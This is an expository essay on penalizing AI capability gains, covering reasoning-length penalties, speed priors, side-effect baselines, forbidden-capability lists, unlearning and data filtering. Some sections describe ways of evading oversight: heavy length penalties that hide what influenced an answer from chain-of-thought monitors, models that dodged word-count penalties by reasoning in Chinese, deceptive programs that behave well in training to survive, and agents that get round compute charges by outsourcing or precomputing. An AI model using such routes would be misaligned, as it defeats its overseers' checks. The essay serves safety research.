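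Arora and Zanette charge only correct answers, and compare each with other correct answers to the same question:

reward = 1[correct] · (1 − α · σ((length − mean)/standard deviation))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a correct answer of average length receives a reward of 0.95 and an extremely long one receives about 0.9, so a correct answer always scores higher than an incorrect one, however short the incorrect one is.

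*Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) tested another penalty that compares answers within a group. *DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) gave no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) started from a method that already penalized length, then reduced the penalty for steps that set out the reasoning and increased it for repeated sentences.

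| Experiment | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Selective Latent Thinking*, 1B model, school mathematics | 78 → 29 | 53.9% → 35.6% |
| Arora and Zanette, 7B model, MATH | about 4,000 → 2,800 | about 1% lower |
| Arora and Zanette, 7B model, AIME 2024 | about 14,000 → 9,000 | about 2% lower |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, seven benchmarks | 8,809 → 2,993 | 68.4% → 60.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, seven benchmarks | 9,250 → 3,967 | 68.9% → 64.4% |
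| Liu and colleagues, 7B model, five benchmarks | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0% → 69.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, 1.5B model, six benchmarks | 7,188 → 6,963 | 62.1% → 62.1% |

Some of these savings would have happened without a penalty. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for accuracy alone, its answers shrank to 5,998 tokens and its accuracy rose to 70.6%. Compared with that model, the one trained with the penalty used about 2,000 fewer tokens per answer, but its accuracy was more than six percentage points lower. Wang and colleagues also found that a larger penalty shortened answers faster but lost more accuracy for the same saving. Early in training, the shorter answers to a question were more often correct, but this advantage faded as the pressure to shorten answers continued.

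Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to the training algorithm rather than the penalty. At the start of their training, nearly half of the questions gave the model nothing to learn from, because all 16 of its answers received zero reward, mostly for being too long. They excluded questions on which every answer received the same reward, and made two changes to how the algorithm adjusts the network. With these changes, even the simple cutoff did not reduce accuracy on any of the five benchmarks. More elaborate penalties then only moved the model along the same trade-off between length and accuracy.

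A length penalty can also backfire. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), two small models trained normally until they had compressed their answers by a factor of about 1.6. Accuracy then fell to zero, and the models filled the maximum length with repeated text. The paper calls this a hard limit and suggests that each problem needs a minimum number of intermediate tokens. Such a minimum may exist, but 1.6 can't be a general limit, because Liu and colleagues compressed a 1.5B model's answers more than fourfold while improving its accuracy.

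### What the token charge compares

These methods would need changes before a designer could use them to restrain capability. The penalties of Arora and Zanette and of Wang and colleagues compare a model's answers with each other, so if the model started thinking ten times as long about everything, its average penalty would stay the same. A fixed cutoff would at least register the increase.

*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) charges more per token for problems the model already solves more often. The charge for a problem it solves eight times in ten is roughly eight times the charge for one it solves once in ten. This makes sense for saving money, since long answers to easy questions are often wasteful. But it is unsuitable for a capability penalty, because the charge is lowest when the model is working on problems it can't yet solve.

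Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user state a length in the prompt. One version of their reward is

reward = 1[correct] − α · |target − length|

so the model loses reward for stopping early as well as for running over. This gives the user control over how much computation the model spends, but it also means that whoever writes the prompt can raise the limit.

Arora and Zanette found that a common step in training can also cancel the designer's choice of scale. Many algorithms take a group of answers, subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose every answer is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The average is then 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer gets

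(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

whatever α is. When they included this step, both length and accuracy dropped rapidly. A designer who tried to soften a capability penalty by halving β could run into the same problem.

### Whether shorter reasoning hides more

People can read a model's chain of thought to check why it gave an answer, but a model rewarded for brevity may leave out something they need to see. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three models, using a fixed cutoff, the L1 method and a penalty that compares answers within a group.

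One test measured how much the chain of thought helped other language models predict the trained model's answers to related questions. It helped significantly less after training in 11 of 15 settings. On Olmo3-7B, the L1 method cut the reasoning by about 70%, and the gain in prediction fell from 38.4% of the maximum possible to about 21%. Most of the losses came from less consistent answers rather than missing information. For example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level and gave that as its reason. After training, it gave much the same reason but followed it less reliably. However, one method cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and made its answers easier to predict.

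In another test, the question contained a misleading influence, and a monitor tried to detect its effect from the reasoning alone. When the influence was the user's own opinions, the monitor's score never fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it was a planted sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong diagnosis, the tightest length target lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. Of the Qwen3-8B responses that followed the planted sentence, the monitor classified 40% as having ignored it, compared with 6% before training.

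A moderate charge therefore seems to leave this kind of monitoring mostly intact, but a heavy one can hide what influenced an answer. A designer who wants to restrain capability would probably need a heavy charge. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested small models answering questions, not agents that act over many steps.

A model can also shorten its text without reducing its reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which models trained with a penalty on word count learned to avoid it by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to reason in a reserved set of abstract symbols instead of ordinary text. Counting the words or reading the reasoning would reveal little about how that model reached its answer.

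### Favouring fast programs

A length penalty applies to individual answers. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, instead gives less weight to whole programs that run slowly. A prior is the weight someone gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and here the hypotheses are programs that might have produced a sequence of symbols.

Imagine running every program in rounds. In round i, a program p that is |p| bits long gets 2^(i − |p|) steps. The speed prior of a sequence x is

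S(x) = Σ_i 2^(−i) · Σ_p 2^(−|p|)

where the inner sum covers the programs that print x within their allowance for round i. A program that takes twice as long has to wait one more round, which halves its weight.

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a simpler variant that divides each program's weight by its running time t:

S(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

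They proved limits on how badly someone who predicts with such a prior can do. The reason is easiest to see for a sequence of 0s and 1s with no randomness. Suppose we always predict whichever symbol has more weight. Each time we are wrong, the true sequence had at most half of the remaining weight, so after m mistakes it has at most 2^(−m). But the program that really produces the sequence always contributes 2^(−|p|)/t, so

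m ≤ |p| + log₂ t

If that program is 100 bits long and takes n² steps to print n symbols, we make at most about 140 mistakes in the first million predictions.

For random sequences, Filan and colleagues compare the variant with an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. If a computer can estimate those probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length, the variant's extra loss after n predictions is at most

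2D + 2√(L · D)

where L is the ideal predictor's loss and D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they proved good predictions only for sequences without randomness. Neither prior is practical, since no algorithm can compute either of them in polynomial time.

A speed prior penalizes computation much less heavily than a fixed penalty per step does. Under the variant, a million steps reduce a program's weight by the same factor as 20 extra bits of length, and two million steps by the same factor as 21. It also favours storing an answer over computing it. A three-digit code takes about 10 bits to store, so a program that contains the code has far more weight than one that spends a million steps decrypting the note.

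### Would fast programs be honest?

Some alignment researchers have hoped that favouring fast programs would make deception less likely. Suppose two programs do equally well in training. One simply does the task. The other has a different goal, and does the task after working out that it is in training and that good behaviour will help it survive to pursue that goal later. This extra reasoning makes the deceptive program slower, so a speed prior gives it less weight.

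The difference may be tiny, though. If the task takes a million steps and the plotting takes 10,000, the variant reduces the deceptive program's weight by the equivalent of 0.014 bits. If the deceptive program is even one bit shorter, it has more weight overall. It could also decide once to cooperate and store that decision, which would spread the extra work over every later task.

A more basic reply is that removing the plotting from a deceptive program may not leave an honest program that can do the task. When a task involves too many situations to store a response for each, the fastest program may be one that has a goal and works out what to do. That program could have any of the goals that lead to the same behaviour in training, and removing its goal would also remove its way of doing the task. In 2018 Paul Christiano posed a version of this as an open question, asking whether the smallest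 circuit that performs a task could contain its own goal-seeking process.

Ordinary training doesn't apply a speed prior. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whatever it is computing, so a penalty on tokens doesn't discourage plotting that fits within that arithmetic.

### More capability for the same computation

Suppose the designer sets the charge at 0.0002 per step. The charge for decrypting the note is then 200, twice what the safe is worth, so the agent doesn't decrypt it directly. But it may be able to get the code in other ways.

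The agent could send the note to another machine. If sending the note and reading the reply takes 1,000 steps, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.2 and gains 99.9. Halpern and Pass's framework lets an agent's utility depend on the complexity of every machine, so in principle the designer can penalize the other computer's work too. In practice, the designer has to know about that computer and separate the steps the agent caused from those the computer would have run anyway. A penalty on rented hardware would cover a paid cloud service but not a free website.

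The agent could also use results that it or somebody else stored in advance. Suppose a million steps are enough to build a table that decrypts every note from the same manufacturer. Opening one safe doesn't justify the charge of 200 for those steps, but opening three is worth almost 300. If the agent built the table before the charge applied, even the first safe is worth opening. Trained networks work partly like this, since the developer does a great deal of computation in advance and the finished model uses the results with little further computation.

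Finally, it could use a better algorithm. After training by Liu and colleagues, a 1.5B model could produce 128 answers to a competition problem in 52 seconds on average, whereas the original model took 59 seconds to produce one. At least one of the 128 answers was correct on 80% of the problems, compared with about 30% for the original's single answer. Producing 128 answers helps only if something can pick out the right one, which an agent can do if it recognises the right key when it tries it.

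Better design can have a similar effect on a whole model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, the new model uses 16 billion of its parameters (numbers adjusted in training) for each token it writes, compared with 49 billion for the earlier V4-Pro. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of the new model scored 74.1 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, against 73.5 for V4-Pro, and 79.4 against 76.8 on a programming test. It scored much lower on factual recall, at 42.3 against 55.2. A charge based on computation per token would have fallen by about two-thirds, with little loss of ability on many of the tests.

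A compute charge also gives the agent a reason to look for such improvements. Suppose it could spend 400,000 steps finding a method that decrypts the note in 10,000. At 0.0002 per step, the charge is 80 for the search and 2 for the decryption, so the agent still gains 17.9 from the first safe and 97.9 from each later one. Without the charge, an agent with no shortage of time could run the slow method and would have no reason to improve its algorithms.

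## What to compare against when the agent must learn

A penalty on new capability needs a baseline, which is the situation the designer compares the agent's present capability against. For an agent with one slip to read and one safe to open, comparing reading with doing nothing was enough. Choosing a baseline is harder when the agent's work involves learning, because doing the work well makes the agent more capable.

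### Three baselines from research on side effects

The starting-state baseline compares the state at step t with the state at step 0. The inaction baseline compares it with the state that would exist at step t if the agent had done nothing since step 0. The stepwise inaction baseline compares it with the state that would exist at step t if the agent had done nothing since step t − 1, so this baseline includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions.

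"Doing nothing" has two meanings in this literature, and they differ a great deal once the agent can learn. For Armstrong and Levinstein, it means that nobody ever turned the AI on. They imagine the switch-on signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so the AI can compare two outcomes that could both happen. Krakovna and colleagues instead give the agent an action that has the same effect as being off for one step.

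The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline contains a broken vase too. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which is a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The designer makes one prediction from the current state and another from the baseline state, and compares them. Turner's team compared them at a single later step, whereas Krakovna and colleagues used a weighted average over all later steps:

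rollout value(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V(state after k more steps of doing nothing)

### The sushi and the vase

Two gridworlds show how a baseline can go wrong. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. On the way, it can remove the sushi from the belt without taking extra steps, but doing so earns no task reward.

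In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode continues until step 20. The designer wants the agent to rescue the vase and then leave it alone.

Krakovna and colleagues scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. The table shows how agents with penalties scored, including the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalize only losses and those that penalize any change.

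| Gridworld and penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: unreachability | pass | pass | pass |
| Sushi: relative reachability or attainable utility | fail | pass | pass |
| Vase: discounted unreachability or relative reachability | pass | fail | pass |
| Vase: undiscounted unreachability | pass | pass | pass |
| Vase: undiscounted relative reachability, losses only | pass | pass | pass |
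| Vase: undiscounted relative reachability, any change | pass | fail | pass |
| Vase: attainable utility, losses only | pass | mixed | pass |
| Vase: attainable utility, any change | pass | fail | pass |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent in Sushi took the customer's food off the belt and scored 0, worse than with no penalty. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent would be penalized if somebody ate it, even though the agent didn't cause that. Researchers call taking the food to avoid this penalty interference. Unreachability avoided interference only by accident, because its penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does, as in the Box gridworld.

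With the inaction baseline, the agent in Vase collected its reward of 50 and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every remaining step. Undoing the change to avoid this penalty is called offsetting. Offsetting disappeared when the penalty was undiscounted and covered only losses, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. The stepwise baseline also prevents offsetting, because the agent incurs the penalty for each change only once.

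These failures are unlikely to be specific to one team's code, because Turner's team found the same pattern when it ran its own agents on the Interference and Offset levels.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) defined interference incentives precisely. An objective creates one if some policy scores higher than the default policy when the task reward is removed and only the penalty or bonus remains. They tested a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, in a version of Sushi where taking the dish required a longer path. The agent interfered once per episode. When they counted only future tasks that would also have been possible after doing nothing, it never interfered. With a neural network estimating the bonus, the same change reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. They proved that their method avoids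 interference incentives in deterministic environments.

### Avoiding knowledge and forgetting it

These experiments concerned lost options and broken objects, so applying them to learning is an inference. Suppose capability is measured as the agent's chance of opening the safe if it had to enter a code immediately, and a screen on the wall will show the code at step 5. Under a starting-state baseline, an agent that sits still sees the code and is penalized for a capability gain of 0.999, but it can avoid the penalty by covering its camera at step 4. Covering the camera scores higher even if the agent gets no reward for opening the safe, so this is an interference incentive by the definition above.

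The starting-state baseline also penalizes all the learning the task needs. A delivery agent, for example, has to learn streets, customers and opening hours. After a year it knows much more than it did at the start, so it incurs a larger penalty at every step than a new agent doing the same work.

Offsetting here takes the form of deliberately forgetting what was learned. Suppose a job lasts 20 steps. The agent reads a parcel label carrying 4 bits at step 2, then posts the parcel and receives its reward at step 3. If the agent would not have seen the label had it done nothing, the inaction baseline penalizes those 4 bits at every step for as long as the agent remembers them. At 0.2 per bit per step, the total penalty is 15.2 if the agent remembers the label until the end, and 1.6 if it forgets the label straight after posting.

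Forgetting a used label does no harm, but an agent that erases a delivery route its owner needs again tomorrow is more like the robot that puts the vase back. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) draw this distinction for physical changes. Offsetting is desirable when it undoes something that was only a means to the task, such as leaving the front door open on the way to the shops, but undesirable when it undoes the result the task was meant to achieve. They conclude that researchers need a new baseline, because the existing ones either allow both kinds of offsetting or prevent both.

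*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020, posting as Vika) suggests two ways around this. One is to keep the inaction baseline but reward the agent for as long as the vase is intact, so that the agent loses reward by breaking it. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state, that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh other side effects, and that an agent still receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

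The other suggestion is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. Applied to learning, this would remove the agent's reason to forget, but the new baseline would include whatever the agent had learned by then. An agent that read the slip one step before receiving the reward would incur the penalty for only that step.

An agent might also limit itself in advance. According to a comment on *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, this can happen under any of the three baselines. If completing the task would leave the agent better able to achieve an auxiliary goal, it may give up a little reward to restrict what it can do later. An agent that expected to see the code during its work might disable the motor that turns the dial. A designer might welcome that, unless the agent also needed the motor for the task.

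### Starting to learn and then waiting

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to forget, since it has already incurred the whole penalty for what it knows. But it can also learn with almost no penalty. Suppose the agent writes to the manufacturer of the safe, and a reply with the code arrives 1,000 steps later. Sending the letter doesn't change its immediate chance of opening the safe. When the reply comes, the agent would have received it even if it had done nothing on that step, so without rollouts the measured gain is zero at every step. Starting a long download or training run and then waiting would work the same way.

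Rollouts help only if they extend far enough ahead. The nine-step comparison that Turner's team used would miss the letter. The weighted average includes every future step, but it multiplies a gain that arrives after n steps by γ^n. With γ = 0.996, the reply counts for 1.8% of its full value, and with γ = 0.99, about 0.004%. To penalize slow learning properly, a designer needs a discount factor very close to 1 and a model that can predict what the agent will learn much later.

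Even an accurate rollout gives the agent no incentive to prevent harm it has already been penalized for, as Vika illustrates with a car. The agent accelerates towards its destination, and if it did nothing more it would run a red light and hit a pedestrian. With the rollout, the agent incurs the penalty for this when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent gains nothing by braking. Similarly, suppose an agent starts a training program that will run for 10,000 steps when its task needs only 100. It incurs the penalty for all 10,000 at the start, whether or not it stops the program early. Under the inaction baseline, it would still have a reason to stop.

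The penalty also depends on what the agent does in the rollout. Lindner and colleagues point out that if it does nothing after its first action, it can jump but can't plan its landing. By the same reasoning, an agent could download a textbook without penalty, because in the rollout it never opens the book. It would still be penalized for each page it later read. Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent follow its current policy in the rollout. Downloading the book would then count as a gain, but so would every other action before the reading began, because each of those rollouts would include the same future reading.

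Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for that long. The agent can then offset its actions within the period but not afterwards. They think this may be desirable because reversing old changes can harm people who have come to rely on them. For an agent that learns, the period would determine how long it has to retain a fact before it gains nothing by forgetting it. Anything the agent learned after the period ended would still fall outside the comparison.

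### What an agent learns by doing nothing

The screen on the wall causes a different problem under the inaction baseline. If doing nothing means sitting still with the camera on, an inactive agent also learns the code at step 5. Its chance of opening the safe is then 1, the same as the real agent's, so the real agent gets no penalty for reading the screen. The formula works as intended, because the agent did nothing to get the code, but it can now open the safe.

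If doing nothing means never having been turned on, as Armstrong and Levinstein propose, an inactive agent learns nothing. Everything the agent sees, including the code on the screen, then counts in full as a capability gain, so the agent again has a reason to cover its camera. A designer who wants the agent to stay ignorant may accept this, but one who is worried only about agents that seek out capability will prefer a comparison in which the inactive agent's camera stays on.

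Thinking raises the same question, because an agent can decrypt a note while sitting still. If only movements and messages count as actions, an inactive agent has a million steps to work out the code, so decryption isn't penalized. To prevent this, the designer has to treat each computation as an action, as Russell and Wefald did, and define an inactive agent as one that doesn't think.

Sometimes doing nothing is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where the car crashes if the agent does nothing at any point. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car does no further damage, so the agent incurs no penalty for it. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human while the car is moving.

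A penalty on gains makes the opposite error. The driver of a wrecked car can't go anywhere or learn anything about the road ahead, so by comparison ordinary driving counts as a large gain in capability at every moment. This penalty was useful in the off-switch gridworlds, where the agent kept running by disabling its switch, but the formula also penalizes a driver who keeps going by steering.

A better baseline for the driver would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues say this is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest experts could design a safe default policy, but warn that this takes time and isn't always possible. They consider it an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

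Learning also makes it hard for an agent to act without a penalty. Even in a stable environment, an agent that walks to the post office sees a street that an inactive agent never sees. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in environments where small disturbances have large effects, so that almost any action leads far from the baseline. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from acting, and a light one allows harmful actions. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over chance events, instead of two particular histories. This would remove differences due to luck, but the agent would still have learned things that an inactive agent would not.

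### Baselines for learners

Since a working agent can't avoid learning, a designer might use a baseline that includes some learning. Suppose the parcel label and the slip with the code are in the same drawer. The label carries 4 bits and the slip 9.97. As we saw, no single penalty per bit lets the agent read the label but not the slip. If the baseline includes the information on the label, the designer can raise the penalty without stopping the agent from doing its job.

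The table compares four candidates. It assumes that one in four typical learners reads both the label and the slip, and that the designers' schedule allows 5 bits per parcel.

| Baseline | Bits without penalty | Penalized bits, label only | Penalized bits, label and slip | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with learning frozen | 0 | 4 | 13.97 | Which parts of the agent store what it learns |
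| The least learning that completes the task | 4 | 0 | 9.97 | Every way of doing the task |
| A typical learner on the same task | 6.49 | 0 | 7.47 | What other agents learn from the task |
| A schedule set by the designers | 5 | 0 | 8.97 | How much learning the task will require |

To use a frozen copy, the designer saves the agent as it was at the start and puts the copy in the agent's present situation. Both have the same tools, money and surroundings, so any difference between them comes from learning. This is probably the easiest of the four to set up for a neural network, because developers can save its weights. But a language model with fixed weights can still use what it has just read, so the designer has to decide whether to clear that too. If the designer clears it, the copy can't use the label and posts the parcel at random. This baseline then has the main faults of the starting-state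 baseline, because it rewards an agent for learning as little as possible, for example by covering its camera.

The least learning that completes the task is the most appealing baseline in principle:

allowance = min over policies π that complete the task of learning(π)

This baseline permits reading the label and penalizes reading the whole slip. But to calculate the minimum, the designer has to consider every policy that completes the task, which is much harder than finding one. The minimum also depends on how well the task must be done. If the agent may post one parcel in ten to the wrong address, it falls from 4 bits to 3.14. If a scanner and a sorting machine could post the parcel without the agent knowing the address, the minimum is zero, so even reading the label incurs a penalty. An agent under this baseline has a reason to find the way of working in which it learns least, even if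 that way is slow or expensive.

A typical learner is easier to obtain, because the designer can run other agents on the same task and measure what they know afterwards. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggests a similar approach, training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of doing nothing. This would deal with the winding road, since even a poor driver steers. The agent is then not penalized for learning whatever its peers usually learn. That is reasonable for what they learn from labels, but not for what some of them learn by reading slips out of curiosity. The comparison also discourages an agent from learning more than its peers when doing so would help with the job, for example by finding out why parcels to one street keep coming back.

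A schedule requires no simulation of other agents. The designers state in advance how much the agent may learn by each stage, and penalize only the excess. Suppose they expect 16 possible addresses. If there are actually 64, the label carries 6 bits, and the agent is penalized for learning what its task requires. If there are only 4, the label carries 2 bits, and the agent can learn 3 more bits about anything else without penalty.

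Unused allowance is a problem for every baseline in the table that counts only total bits, except the frozen copy. A tip that gives the right code half the time carries just under 4 bits, about the same as the label, but is worth about 50 to the agent, compared with 18.75 for the label. An agent with 4 penalty-free bits and access to such a tip will take the tip and post the parcel at random, however high the penalty on further bits.

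The designer can prevent this by setting a separate allowance for each subject, such as 4 bits for the label and none for the code. The whole slip then counts against the agent, and a penalty just above 10.02 per bit deters an agent that must read all or none of the slip from reading it. Separate allowances don't fix the typical-learner baseline, because the one in four learners who read the slip raise the average knowledge of the code by 2.49 bits, enough for a tip that is right about a third of the time. For the other baselines, the designer has to decide in advance which subjects get no allowance.

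## Why forbidden capabilities are hard to list

A designer who sets the allowance for the safe's code at zero has started a list of forbidden capabilities. Extending that list is the simplest alternative to a general measure. The designer names the dangerous capabilities and penalizes only gains in those:

penalty = β · Σ_c max(ability at c now − ability at c in the baseline, 0)

where the sum covers every capability c on the list. If "opening safes" is the only entry, a delivery agent can learn streets, labels and opening hours without penalty. The designer can then make β as large as they like, which a single price per bit never allowed. The hard part is deciding what to put on the list.

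### One skill with two uses

Suppose the agent works for a locksmith. When customers forget their codes, it opens their safes by listening to the clicks of the dial. A burglar needs the same skill. Putting that skill on the list of forbidden capabilities would stop the agent from doing its job, but leaving it off would let the agent learn to open a stranger's safe without penalty. A customer's safe differs from a stranger's in who owns it, which isn't a fact about the agent's abilities.

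*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) discusses this difficulty for machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a network after training. Detailed information about software vulnerabilities helps defenders as well as attackers. Removing it could make a model less safe, because the model might no longer recognise and avoid similar vulnerabilities.

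They argue that unlearning gets harder as the target gets less specific. Removing the effect of particular training examples, such as one person's data, is relatively straightforward. General knowledge spread over many documents is harder to remove. The hardest targets are knowledge whose danger depends on the context and abilities that come from combining several basic skills. They conclude that unlearning is better suited to removing data than to controlling capabilities. Their paper is a review, so this ranking rests on argument and other people's experiments.

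A designer could make the forbidden category broad enough to cover everything dangerous, for example by banning the locksmith's agent from learning about sound. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) considers a similar approach, removing all of high-school chemistry so that a model can't derive anything dangerous from it, and judges that this would probably remove too much.

### Permitted parts that combine

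A household agent never needs to open safes, so its designer can forbid it to interpret the clicks of a lock without making it less useful. The agent still learns to turn an oven dial precisely, to hear a tap dripping two rooms away, and, by playing guessing games with the children, to rule out possibilities one by one. The designer has approved all three skills, which together are most of what a safe-cracker needs.

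To prevent this, the designer has to check combinations as well as single skills. With 50 permitted skills there are

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs

50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples

One person spending ten minutes on each combination would need about five working weeks for the pairs and more than a year and a half for the triples. A 51st skill adds another 50 pairs and 1,225 triples. Most combinations are obviously harmless, but a reviewer who stopped after the pairs would miss the safe, which takes three skills.

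Barez and colleagues make the same point about networks. A fact may be stored in a fairly specific place, but a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge interacting, and the pieces may all be harmless. So a model that no longer reproduces the removed text may still be able to rebuild the capability from what remains. They expect designers to redefine the target repeatedly as new forms of the capability are discovered. With current unlearning methods, each round also damages the rest of the model, and the damage accumulates.

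Instead of checking combinations of skills, the designer could regularly test whether the agent can open a safe. This would detect the capability however the agent had acquired it, if somebody had thought to test for it. But the penalty would fall on whichever skill the agent learned last. If that skill was ruling out possibilities, learned from a children's game, the agent would be penalized for learning the game because its chance of opening the safe rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

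### Facts that nobody wrote down

Suppose the designer removes every document that contains the code 417. Three household notes remain, and none of them gives the code.

| What the agent reads | Codes still possible |
|---|---|
| The digits add up to 12 | 73 |
| The first digit is four times the second | 30 |
| The code is odd | 500 |
| All three notes | 1 |

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models can make such inferences from facts scattered across their training data. The researchers gave five large cities meaningless names, such as City 50337, and trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and direction between these places and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The 25,225 training examples never identified the hidden cities. When asked which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time. They could also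 use the inference to answer other questions. Given a choice between the typical foods of neighbouring countries, they assigned the right one an average probability of 57%.

The researchers also tried putting up to 200 examples in the prompt, without letting the model reason in writing. This essentially failed, which suggests that the trained models had worked out the cities during training rather than when asked.

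Another task involved coins that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a single training example provides little evidence of a coin's bias. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models, the researchers could correctly identify the coin from the probabilities the trained model assigned. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they tried with both.

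Those models are now several generations old. Even then, Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought it unlikely to appear in safety-relevant cases, which would require much more complicated inferences. They had also built each dataset around the hidden fact, whereas in ordinary training data the hints would be scattered among irrelevant documents.

In later experiments, models drew broader conclusions from narrow data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and could sometimes describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names and it started to behave as if it lived in that century. Anyone checking its training documents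 one at a time would have found only bird names. However, these models generalized about how to behave, which is easier than reconstructing a missing piece of science.

Penalizing the agent's confidence in the code, wherever that confidence came from, would cover the three notes. But it would also give the agent a reason to avoid notes it needed for other purposes.

### Where short lists work

A designer can list everything in a small enough domain. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where someone who wants a program to avoid the centre can forbid that square and be certain that no other square does the same job. There are at most 19,683 boards, because each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks. The last example had about as many triples, but a person has to think about each of those, whereas a computer can check every board in a moment.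 Arbital contrasts tic-tac-toe with the word "poisonous", which sounds like one simple category but covers an extremely complicated set of molecules.

Scientific subjects fall in between, and a list can work surprisingly well for them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop language models from learning biology that could be misused. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict version sent flagged documents from the final phase to a trained classifier, which restored nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

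The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they couldn't compare possible answers, and the researchers found no loss on standard tests of other abilities. Barez and colleagues report that models can quickly relearn what unlearning removed, sometimes after a little further training on unrelated text. The filtered models, by contrast, resisted relearning the forbidden subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after training withstood.

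When O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them, so an agent with a search engine could look them up. A separate technique, which disrupts how the network processes the subject, stopped models from using the passage. No combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

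If a designer tested for a listed capability without reference material, the test would miss it in a filtered agent that could answer every question after one search. Allowing reference material would reveal the capability from the start, so there would be no gain to penalize.

Filtering training data also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge.

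*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) extended the approach by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as the forbidden subject. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, training on the filtered data was about 7,000 times less efficient for learning to predict medical text. The effect grew with more computation, which is encouraging because larger models might have inferred the missing material. The filter also worked with imperfectly labelled examples. Medicine was a convenient subject for an experiment, but few people would want an assistant that knew none, so successful filtering doesn't solve the locksmith's problem.

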